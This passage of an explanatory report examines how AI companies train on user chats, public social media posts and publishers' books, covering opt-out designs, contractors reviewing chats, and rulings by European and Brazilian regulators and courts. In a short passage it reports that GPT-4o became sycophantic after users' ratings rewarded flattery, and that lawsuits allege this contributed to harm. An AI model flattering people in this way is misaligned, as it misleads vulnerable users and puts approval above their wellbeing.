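| Microsoft (May 2025) | Training on, with an opt-out | Limited | Not specified | Excluded in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
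| Meta (May 2025) | Training on, with no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | Yes, according to contractors | Not specified |
| Amazon (May 2025) | Policies silent; a notice in the chatbot permits it | Indefinite | The notice mentions review, but not who does it | Excluded in Amazon Bedrock |

King and colleagues are concerned about the difference shown in the last column. When a law firm buys ChatGPT for its staff, their chats are excluded from training by default, while a person who types a legal problem into the free version has to find a setting to opt out. The companies have a commercial reason for this difference, because few businesses would send a supplier confidential documents on consumer terms. The companies can evidently run a chatbot without training on what its users type when a customer has enough bargaining power to insist on it.

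### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic alone among the six had a policy of training on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had explicitly opted in. On 28 August it announced new terms for its free and paid consumer plans, which also covered coding sessions run from those accounts. The terms did not change for business, government and education customers, or for developers using Anthropic's API.

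Existing users saw a pop-up about updates to the consumer terms, with a large "Accept" button. A switch below it, in smaller type and on by default, let Anthropic use their chats and coding sessions to train and improve its models. Users could postpone the decision until 28 September, which Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users made the choice when they signed up.

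Someone who clicked "Accept" and left the switch alone had agreed to let Anthropic train on their future chats and keep them for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic explained that models take years to develop, and that keeping data for longer makes successive models more consistent and helps it spot patterns of misuse. It said real conversations would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, so that they flagged fewer harmless chats, and would help later models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and not to sell any of the data.

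Reporters and privacy advocates objected mostly to the window, which showed a large button and a notice about terms. Someone in the middle of a task will probably press the button. King and colleagues point out that people rarely change defaults in general, especially when they can't see the effects. They classify Anthropic's new arrangement as opt-out, although a footnote in their paper mistakenly describes the change as a switch to opt-in.

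Anthropic put the question to every user instead of editing its policy and waiting for people to notice. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, has warned companies against such quiet changes. But calling the window a choice is generous, because the switch was on by default. Users who left it on may have wanted to help, or may never have seen it. Two buttons of equal size with nothing preselected would have been no harder to build and would have given a clearer record of what users wanted.

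The new terms covered old conversations only if a user resumed them. Adding one question to a months-old chat about an illness could bring the whole chat under the new terms, including messages written when Anthropic's policy was not to train on them. Users who knew the rule could prevent this by starting a new chat. Users could also delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, though not out of models already trained on it.

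### What opting out at OpenAI leaves in

A ChatGPT user who opts out stops OpenAI from training on new conversations, with an exception for feedback. If the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. Suppose Claire had opted out before writing to her landlord in ChatGPT. Her thumbs-up for the milder letter would have made the whole chat available for training, including the details about her son's asthma, though she would probably have thought she was only praising the letter.

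OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and detached them from the account. A company would prepare chats for training in this way, so a user may delete a chat too late to keep it out of the training data. A user who wants more certainty can start a "temporary chat", which OpenAI does not train on and may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary one.

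Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting that controls training on the full working environment, such as the files the tool can see. Changing the setting in ChatGPT does not affect it.

### The people who read the chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September 2026 investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read some of the chats that users leave available, sometimes from beginning to end, and to rate ChatGPT's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts. A person who worked with the prompts doubted that users knew this was happening.

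Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, describes the procedure in OpenAI's guide for reviewers. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, writes a short summary of what the person seems to want, and assesses four possible answers. In each answer, the reviewer marks at least three passages and explains what is good or bad about them. Too many emojis, for example, can count as a fault. The reviewer then scores each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better).

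The scores are preference data, much like the contractors' rankings for InstructGPT. Unlike a ranking, the marked passages also record which part of an answer the reviewer liked. Cox reports that reviewers were teaching ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop talking about itself as if it were human. This is evidence that OpenAI does use real chats to shape its models. It doesn't show how OpenAI uses the scores in training, or whether reviewers saw a particular user's chat.

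Reviewers don't see usernames. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts ChatGPT has stored from earlier conversations. The summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. This creates the same risk as linking a WildChat user's conversations, because the summary combines details the user gave on separate occasions.

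Before a chat reaches a reviewer, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to find and remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges on its page about the model that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Even if the filter caught every name and address, a neighbour might still recognise Claire from the remaining details, which the reviewer needs to judge the letter.

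OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information but that sensitive details can still get through. According to Constantin, 404 Media also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. Miranda's claim that OpenAI had never explicitly told users this is too strong, since King and colleagues had found human review mentioned in its documents a year earlier. But the information was easy to miss. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on how it trains on chats still did not mention human readers. By December, OpenAI stated on another page, about data in consumer services, that authorised staff and outside service providers could read content to improve its models unless the user had opted out. It also asked users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

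That request is hard to reconcile with how people use the product. Cox points out that many treat ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend. A therapist could do little to help patients who were asked to leave out anything sensitive.

Like OpenAI, other companies have people review users' chats. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review and said it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors working for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the contractors had shared with them.

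Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. How well OpenAI disclosed the practice is likely to matter a great deal.

### When a company must tell people who will receive their data

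On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that did not involve chatbots, and rejected an argument similar to one a company in OpenAI's position might make. Such a company might argue that it does not have to tell Europeans about the reviewers, because a contractor who sees no username cannot tell who wrote a chat.

After Spain's Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with each commenter's name replaced by a code, and kept the key. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Some of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the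 SRB should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

The court accepted part of this. Coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone, an idea that European regulators have since developed in their draft guidelines on anonymisation. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects it, so it depends on whether that organisation can identify them at that time. The SRB could, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could identify them later.

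The court applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely match the GDPR on this point. Constantin concludes that OpenAI's duty to inform users began when it collected their conversations, regardless of what its contractors could find out. That seems right, and if so, the argument about usernames fails. But this does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, because the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of individual firms, and OpenAI does tell users that it sends some content to service providers for "data annotation". Most users would not recognise this as a description of Project Lily, though a lawyer would, and the GDPR also requires information to be clear and easy to find. The court did not have to decide how plainly a company must tell users that people will read what they type.

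### Regulators in Italy and Ireland

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. Constantin reports that €9 million of this was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante objected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's data before identifying its legal basis for doing so. It also found that the company had told people too little about the training, had not reported a March 2023 data breach to the regulator, and had no age checks to keep out children under 13. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month public information campaign, including advertisements on Italian television and radio.

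OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The Garante's reasoning is still of interest because it treated the legal basis as something a company must establish before training starts. A developer that looks for a justification only afterwards has used people's data without first weighing their interests.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has recently achieved more by negotiation. It supervises many American technology companies in the EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages. The companies, which it did not name, have now promised not to do so. They would have obtained the messages through AI agents, programs that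 act for a user and may have access to their email and direct messages.

An inbox contains other people's writing, so if Claire's landlord connected an agent to his email account, it could read her letter about her son even if she had never used a chatbot. She would have no setting to change and no reason to think she needed one. The Data Protection Commission told the companies that training on private communications seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It has also warned them about health data and other specially protected information, and is still discussing the subject with them.

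The regulator was milder about ordinary AI training, reminding people of their right to opt out and encouraging them to check each company's procedure. It apparently does not consider every opt-out system unlawful. But a conversation with a chatbot can be as intimate as an email and contain as much information about people who are not part of it. Chatbot conversations differ from email in that the company is a party to them and the user at least had a chance to read its terms.

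### Would volunteers be enough?

Developers argue that training on real conversations makes their products better. OpenAI says that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft adds that varied conversations help its chatbot with regional languages and cultural references. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants people always to be able to opt out, accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

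Project Lily is the strongest example in the developers' favor. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that an earlier ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, contributed to suicides partly because it agreed with people too readily. A contractor paid to invent prompts is unlikely to reproduce a month of conversation with someone in despair. If reviewers can see how the chatbot behaves in such conversations, they have a chance of correcting it.

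User data can also cause sycophancy. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it had made GPT-4o more sycophantic partly by adding a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in which users had rewarded flattery. Real conversations helped reveal the fault, but the ratings were a poor guide to what the model should do, and OpenAI needed people instructed to look for something other than what users liked.

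King and colleagues object that companies describe how training on chats benefits everyone but leave out the risks to the person whose chat it is. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which in their view makes refusing feel selfish. The risks include hackers stealing stored chats, police or opposing lawyers obtaining them, and a model repeating something it memorised. The memorisation risk is hard to estimate for a single conversation because it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data. King and colleagues want the law to require an opt-in, and want developers to filter personal details from all chats by default.

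Much therefore depends on whether developers could get enough data from users who agree to share it. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so if one in a hundred volunteered, OpenAI would have the conversations of nine million people. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Today's methods use more, but a company of OpenAI's size seems unlikely to run short of volunteers. Anthropic offered Claude to the public for more than two years without training on most consumers' chats, and its models kept up with those of competitors that did. This also weakens any claim that training on everyone's chats is necessary, which developers in Europe must show if they rely on legitimate interest.

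But Anthropic gave up that policy, and presumably thought the extra data was worth the bad publicity. Volunteers also differ from other users. Somebody who confides in a chatbot about an abusive partner has much more reason to refuse than somebody who asks it for recipes. An opt-in would therefore supply many conversations in which the chatbot already does well, but fewer in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

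This is a real problem, and a general switch handles it badly whichever way it is set. If training is on by default, the developer takes the most private conversations from people who never thought about the setting, but if it is off by default, the developer loses nearly all of those conversations. A developer could instead ask permission to use a particular conversation once it is over, when the user knows what is in it. OpenAI's feedback buttons already come close to this, but they would need a sentence beside them explaining that a click lets the company train on the whole conversation and that a person may read it.

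## Meta's use of European users' public posts

On 27 May 2025 Meta began training its AI models on what adults in the European Union had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram since opening their accounts. People who type into a chatbot at least know they are dealing with an AI system, but someone who put holiday photographs on Facebook in 2010 could hardly have guessed that the pictures would help to train one. Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than asking for consent. It announced the plan in advance and offered a form for objecting.

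### The first attempt, in 2024

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the plan in March 2024 and began notifying users on 22 May. By 10 June it had sent Europeans more than two billion emails and in-app messages, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024). A new privacy policy was to take effect on 26 June.

On 6 June noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. It asked regulators to use an urgency procedure that allows them to halt data processing temporarily. noyb (2024) read the new policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, public or not, for an undefined "AI technology", with chats between individuals the only clear exception. The group argued that Meta needed opt-in consent but was instead leaving it to some 400 million Europeans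 to object, through a form that required them to log in and give personal reasons.

Fratta, a director of privacy policy at Meta, replied four days later that the company would use only public posts, comments, photos and captions from adults. He wrote that the form took three clicks and asked for less than competitors' forms did. This plan was much narrower than the policy noyb had read, but both could be accurate, because a policy covers everything a company reserves the right to do. noyb had good reason to go by the policy, since Fratta himself expected Meta to use people's interactions with its AI features later, and by April 2025 the company had added them.

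In the press release *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), Hamburg's data protection commissioner advised people to object before the deadline. On 14 June Meta announced a pause, which gave people more time to object. The Irish regulator had requested the pause on behalf of its European counterparts, although no regulator had ruled that the plan was illegal. Meta called the request a step backwards for European innovation. It said that without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience", and that it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being. DPC (2024) welcomed the pause.

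### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position because national regulators did not have one. The board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

The opinion accepts that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing an AI model if the developer passes the usual three-step test. It lists facts that affect what people could reasonably expect, such as whether the data was public, what relationship they had with the company, and what privacy settings the website offered. A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test may be able to pass it by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires.

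The board also rejected the idea that a finished model never contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data used in training, either by extracting it from the model or through queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. If such a model still contains personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether the developer may keep using it, and another company that adopts it should check how it was trained.

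Meta said in April 2025 that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates what the opinion decided, because the board answered general questions and left individual cases to national regulators. But the opinion did remove the most basic objection, that a developer could never rely on legitimate interest for this purpose.

### The plan that went ahead

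Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced the revised plan on 14 April. The company would train on adults' public content and their conversations with Meta AI to teach its models European dialects, humour and local knowledge. The plan excluded private messages between friends and family, and public data from under-18s' accounts.

The Cologne judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, lists public content beyond status updates: profile pictures, comments, activity in public groups, reviews on Facebook's Marketplace, and photos, videos and sound recordings from public Instagram accounts, along with their metadata. Malta's regulator warned users in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) that the public content included past as well as future posts.

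In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) quotes Meta's objection form, which excludes private messages from AI training unless someone in the chat "chooses to share those messages with our AIs". Pesch gives the example of a person who has an AI feature transcribe a voice message, perhaps without the sender's knowledge.

Users could keep their posts out of the training data by objecting or by making the posts private, which took a single setting on Facebook. Meta promised to honour objections it had received in 2024. DPC (2025) lists the changes Meta made after regulators' comments: clearer notices, a longer notice period, and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps and throughout Europe. Meta also improved its de-identification and its filters on the training data and the models' answers. The DPC published this list on 21 May 2025, six days before training began. The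 DPC neither declared the plan lawful nor prohibited it, and it required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

### The legitimate interest test in Cologne

On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW had applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency injunction. The judges held a six-hour hearing on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. In such proceedings a German court makes only a summary review. Meta had to show that its factual claims were more likely than not to be true, and the judges could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

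They readily found that Meta had a legitimate interest. Commercial aims can qualify, and Meta had described a specific product, an assistant adapted to regional habits that could answer questions during a chat, help plan a holiday or draft a text. The interest was not speculative, because Meta wanted to start immediately. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, had complained to Meta that ordinary users could not examine the company's reasoning, because it had not published a full account of how it weighed its interests against theirs.

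Necessity was a harder question. The association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta should have to show that it needed every item. The judges rejected that requirement because no developer could meet it, and they saw no alternative they could rely on in emergency proceedings. They thought scraping the web would be more intrusive, since people would lose the safeguards Meta had built into its own platforms, and less useful for learning regional habits.

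The judgment on necessity depends heavily on how Meta described its purpose. If the aim is a chatbot that understands how people in Cologne talk on Facebook, their Facebook posts are almost necessary by definition. If the aim is to offer Europeans a useful chatbot, Meta had already done so. It launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on these posts and nine months after saying it could not launch there. Meta could fairly reply that the March version was worse than it needed to be, but outsiders have no measurements of how much the posts improved it.

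The judges then weighed Meta's interests against those of users. They reasoned that the posts were already public and searchable, so training would rarely expose people to new social or professional harm. They did not consider harms that the finished model might cause, such as disinformation, because these were too hard to foresee and could be challenged separately. They found that the objection form worked, apart from normal error rates, and that about six weeks gave users enough time to decide whether to object. In Meta's favor, they gave weight to the EU's ambition, stated in its AI Act, to become a world leader in trustworthy AI.

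The association also cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. It argued that Meta was doing this by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The judges read "combine" as linking one person's data across services to build a profile, which Meta was not doing. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagreed.

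### Posts from before the announcement

The judges agreed with the critics that users could not have expected this use of their older posts. They set the dividing line at 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. Many people had not heard of AI training before then, and Meta's terms prohibited scraping, which gave users some reason to think their posts were protected. Users could generally expect Meta to improve its products, but not to build a new AI model. Hamburg's commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have set the line at 27 May 2025.

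The court still sided with Meta on the older posts because users could object or hide them. That reasoning relies heavily on the opt-out, which protects people who read Meta's notices and act on them. But noyb pointed out in 2024 that many Facebook accounts are dormant. Their owners posted years ago, seldom log in and may no longer use the email address Meta has for them. The court limited its review to active accounts, which suggests it did not consider dormant ones part of the case. But active users who ignore the notices are in much the same position, and their silence is weak evidence that they don't mind.

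### People who appear in other people's posts

Suppose Claire, the mother in Lyon who wrote to her landlord, has never used Facebook. Her sister posts publicly that Claire's son is in hospital with asthma again. Only the sister can hide the post or object to its use, and if she does neither, Meta may train on it. If the boy's school posts about him, not even the school can object, because Meta did not offer institutional accounts the option to object.

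The judges admitted that people like Claire could not prevent the use of such data. But they considered the intrusion slight, because Meta removed some identifying details and a fact that appears once in an enormous dataset will probably not resurface in a model's answers. That is a reasonable estimate for most single posts, but it is less reassuring for someone many people have written about, such as a teenager at the centre of a local scandal.

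The boy's asthma also falls under the GDPR's ban on using health data. In a 2023 ruling on Meta's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole dataset if a company collects it as one body and it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. The Cologne judges had no doubt that Meta's dataset contained sensitive items. Meta could rely on the exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public" when users had written publicly about themselves, but not when they had written about somebody else.

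The judges got around this by relying on a 2019 ruling that the ban applies to a search engine only once the person concerned asks it to remove a result. They applied the same idea to AI training, at least when the developer is not looking for sensitive data. They reasoned that otherwise nobody could train a large generative model in the EU, and that lawmakers who wanted Europe to lead in AI cannot have intended that.

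The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the judgment. Claire can search for her son's name, find a link and get the search engine to stop showing it, but she cannot search Meta's training data, so she may never learn that it contains something she would want removed. The practical argument is stronger, because a strict reading of the law would rule out nearly all large-scale training, including on scraped web pages. But that is an argument for changing the law, which judges have less freedom to do than lawmakers. The court noted that the point might have to go to the EU's Court of Justice in the full proceedings.

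### What a later objection can undo

The judges accepted that Meta could do little to remove a person's data from a model it had already trained, which seriously restricts the right to deletion. Meta told them it would leave the person's data out of future training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. The association did not argue against this in detail.

Fading may well happen in models that Meta keeps retraining, but it does not affect copies of a model that Meta has already released. In 2024 Fratta described the planned model as one "that we release openly", and anyone who downloads such a model can keep and run that version indefinitely. The possibility of irreversible harm is normally a good reason for a court to order a temporary halt. But a halt would have lasted until the end of full proceedings, possibly for years, and Meta would have lost that time even if it eventually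 won.

### What courts and regulators have decided since

Pesch criticised the Cologne court's procedure as well as its judgment, drawing on two people who had attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. The judges relied on statements by a Meta product director, which they called affirmations in lieu of an oath. Lying in such an affirmation is a crime, but by Pesch's account the statements did not meet the formal requirements. The judges also gave weight to the DPC's statement, which had appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. The commercial law firm Freshfields (2025) found the judgment convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) recommended the court's reasoning as a guide for any company that wants to train AI on customer data.

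In 2024 the office of Hamburg's commissioner argued that language models do not contain personal data. At the Cologne hearing the commissioner dropped that view, according to Pesch's sources, and announced an urgency procedure to stop Meta in Germany. Five days later, after the judgment, he abandoned the procedure for the sake of a consistent European approach.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied for another injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because it came too late to be urgent. SOMI had known of the plan since April, but argued that the details had emerged only at the Cologne hearing, which left very little time before training started. The ruling means that consumer groups have to sue while they still know little about what a company will do.

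The Schleswig judges were more sceptical about the data than those in Cologne. Meta had conceded that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low. The judges concluded that the model must contain such data, and that Meta's measures had by no means ruled out the inclusion of data about children, non-users or people's health. Tar (2025), in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*, took the court documents to mean that Meta had probably broken the law. Meta denied this, and SOMI vowed to continue its legal action. Under Opinion 28/2024, the model might still count as anonymous if the probability were extremely low, but Meta would have to prove that it was.

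Neither court has given a final ruling on the law. The Cologne court found the training lawful after a summary review, while the Schleswig court dismissed its case before reaching that question. Full proceedings or the EU's Court of Justice may answer it, unless new European legislation settles the legal basis first. Nobody disputes that Meta trains on the posts, only whether it has the right to do so.

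### Brazil's order

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, was quicker and more forceful. Meta's new policy took effect there in June 2024, and on 2 July the ANPD ordered the company to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or be fined 50,000 reais a day. Its reasons resembled noyb's. It doubted that legitimate interest was a suitable legal basis, found that Meta had told people too little and made it too hard to object, and was worried about children's data. In response, Meta withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil.

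The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The company had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and exclude data from under-18s' accounts for the time being.

Brazilians ended up with much the same arrangement as Europeans, in which training goes ahead unless a person objects. Brazil reached it in two months through a formal order with a penalty attached. Ireland got Meta to pause without an order, and regulators then spent most of a year negotiating. The longer European process produced more detailed safeguards, but neither authority required Meta to ask for consent.

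### LinkedIn and X

Pesch gives Meta some credit for announcing its plan and offering a way to object, since its rivals had done less. Microsoft's LinkedIn reportedly trained on members' data before updating its privacy policy to say so. When the practice came to light in September 2024, LinkedIn said it was not using data from the EU, and it suspended training on British members' data after the UK regulator raised concerns. In November 2025 it extended the training to EU and British members' data, with the setting on by default and legitimate interest as the legal basis.

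X began training its Grok chatbot on users' posts before dealing with the regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Most of its users learned from a viral post in July 2024 that a default setting allowed this. The DPC took X to the High Court in Dublin in August. X agreed to stop using public posts from European users that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the DPC ended the case in September when X made that commitment permanent. Fortune's *Elon Musk's X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024) reported that noyb had meanwhile filed its own complaints.

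The agreement did not settle whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. That inquiry was still open in February 2026, when the DPC began another into sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. Such cases move slowly. The DPC took more than three and a half years to fine TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China.

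## Books and papers supplied to Google and to academic publishers

Publishers have lawyers and negotiate written agreements, whereas Meta's users could do little more than accept its terms or object. Even so, several publishers now believe that Google trained its Gemini models on books and articles they had supplied for other purposes. In 2024, academic authors made a similar complaint about their own publisher, Taylor & Francis, which had sold Microsoft access to its archive.

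### What the publishers supplied to Google

Hachette Book Group, the textbook publisher Cengage, the journal publisher Elsevier, the novelist Scott Turow and the company that owns his copyrights sued Google in New York on 10 July 2026. They want to represent everyone who owns a registered copyright in a book or journal article that Google copied without permission. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes three Google services that received such works.

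| Service | What Google received | The only use the plaintiffs say they allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Books from publishers, authors and libraries | Making the text searchable and showing short extracts |
| Google Play Books | Digital books from publishers and authors | Selling authorised ebooks |
| Google Scholar | Full copies of millions of journal articles | Helping people find articles and linking to lawful copies |

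The last column gives the plaintiffs' account of agreements that they never quote. They do quote an internal Google analysis that mentions "restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content". This supports their account for some books, but the word "certain" suggests that other licences may be looser.

Google Books also includes many books that Google scanned in libraries rather than received from publishers. Authors sued over the scanning, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it was fair use, since Google had copied the books to let the public search them and see snippets. The plaintiffs argue that the ruling protects only that service. The court did not rule on AI training either way, because nobody had asked it to.

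### How the files allegedly reached Gemini

The plaintiffs allege that Google copied works from all three services to train early versions of its models. The plaintiffs' definition of Gemini includes LaMDA, the model used in the Wordcraft workshop.

The publishers' best evidence is a set of internal remarks at Google. According to Hachette Book Group, Google found that training only on public domain books lowered the model's scores on several benchmarks, so its AI teams chose to use copyrighted books. Google was warned internally that using books publishers had provided to Play Books was "highly problematic" and could lead to fines of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Google also predicted that publishers might withdraw their books or sue. Gemini's lead engineer allegedly said, "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess."

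Google's *Reply in Support of Request for Pre-Motion Conference* (2026), a letter to the New York judge, complains that the plaintiffs were using information about Google Books from an older California case. That information came from discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant documents. The remarks are therefore probably genuine, but Google's opponents chose which ones to quote. The warning about legal risk shows only that someone considered using the Play Books files. The engineer's remark is stronger evidence of use, though the quoted words do not identify the data. Google could also have used another source for the copyrighted books its teams chose. The quotations make the allegation much more than a guess, but a list of the files Google trained on would be far better evidence, and the plaintiffs want the court to make Google provide one.

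The publishers' account has changed. Hachette and Cengage first tried to join the California case that writers and illustrators had begun in 2023, as NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026) reports. Their proposed complaint, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, alleged that Google first took their books from pirate sites and from behind paywalls. The July version puts the accusation about Google Books and the other services first and web scraping second. Google may have done both, and the publishers may have learned more in the meantime.

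Scraping could also explain why Gemini can reproduce text from published books. When the plaintiffs asked it to draft a section of an economics textbook, giving only the section's title, it produced several paragraphs of Cengage's *Principles of Economics* almost word for word. This is good evidence that the model learned from the text, but not that the text came from a file Cengage had given Google. The plaintiffs themselves allege that Google's scraped data included pages from b-ok.org, a site that hosted the pirate collection Z-Library, and that Z-Library held all their sample works.

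The plaintiffs also asked Gemini whether it had trained on N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*, and it answered yes. This is weak evidence, because a language model has no access to a list of its training files, and the models tested for *The Leaderboard Illusion* sometimes misidentified even their own developer.

### Google's answer

Google has not yet had to answer these allegations in New York, where the parties are still disputing which court should hear the case. It will probably argue much as it has in California. In a January filing there, Google (2026) described its access to and use of training materials as legitimate, "both as fair use and licensed as applicable". Miller (2026), in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, reports that Google told the judge it had acquired the books and images legitimately.

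These are separate defences, because Google did not need a licence covering AI if the training was fair use. The fair use defence could succeed even if the publishers are right that none of the agreements gave Google permission, because they have sued for copyright infringement and the removal of copyright notices, not for breach of contract.

The licence defence is harder to assess because few of the terms are public. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that the judge in California spent much of a February hearing on Google's existing licences for content on its platforms. The authors suing Google apparently accept that some of these licences cover AI. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) excludes works whose owners expressly licensed them to Google for AI and machine learning.

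Much of the fair use dispute is about market harm. The publishers point out that Google pays the Associated Press, Reddit and Shutterstock for training material, so there is a market in which it could have paid them too. They also claim that Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents, and that such books take sales from human authors. Ryan Sullivan, Google's economist in California, responds to the licensing argument that no fee is owed if training is fair use, so a publisher loses nothing when Google doesn't pay one. Both arguments about licence fees are somewhat circular, because each assumes an answer to whether Google needed a licence. The claim about competing books avoids this problem, but the publishers would have to show that readers buy AI-written books instead of those by human authors.

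### Where the case stands

No court has ruled on whether Google misused the publishers' files. Judge Loretta Preska heard arguments on 8 October 2026 about Google's request to move the case to California and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). Two similar suits against Meta had recently moved from New York to California.

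The argument over where the case should be heard has revealed a little about the contracts. Google told Judge Preska that some of the plaintiffs have agreements with it that require disputes to be heard in California. The plaintiffs mentioned a licence that specifies New York, but Google objected that they had not identified the licence or claimed to be a party to it. Neither side has published the most important clauses, which cover what Google may do with the files.

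The California case is further along, but Judge Eumi Lee has not announced whether the authors may sue as a group. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 she dismissed claims about ten models other than Gemini. The plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, and showing that Google had a book was not enough. The New York publishers will face the same difficulty on their training claim, though they also argue that copying files out of Google Books was unlawful even if no model was trained on them.

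### Taylor & Francis and Microsoft

Taylor & Francis does not deny supplying its authors' work for AI. Its parent company, Informa, announced the agreement with Microsoft in a trading update for investors in May 2024. In *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft*, Potter (2024) puts the initial payment at more than £8 million, with further payments of an undisclosed size over the next three years. Informa said the data would help improve AI systems, and that the agreement limited verbatim extracts and recognised the importance of detailed citations.

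Many authors learned of the agreement only in July, when Ruth Alison Clemens, a literary scholar at Leiden University, posted on X that the publisher had sold data, including her publications, to Microsoft. Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI* (2024) reports that a second agreement, with a company the publisher would not name, came to light the following week. Informa expected the two agreements to bring in 513 million Danish kroner, or about £58 million, in 2024.

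Taylor & Francis told Omnibus that it was giving leading AI companies access to "a range of archive content for research and training purposes". This confirms that the companies have access to the content covered by their agreements and permission to use it for those purposes. It does not show which articles Microsoft received or whether any model has been trained on them, and Potter, a law lecturer, said only that training was a likely use. Clemens reasonably believed that her own work was included, but the publisher's description is too vague to confirm it.

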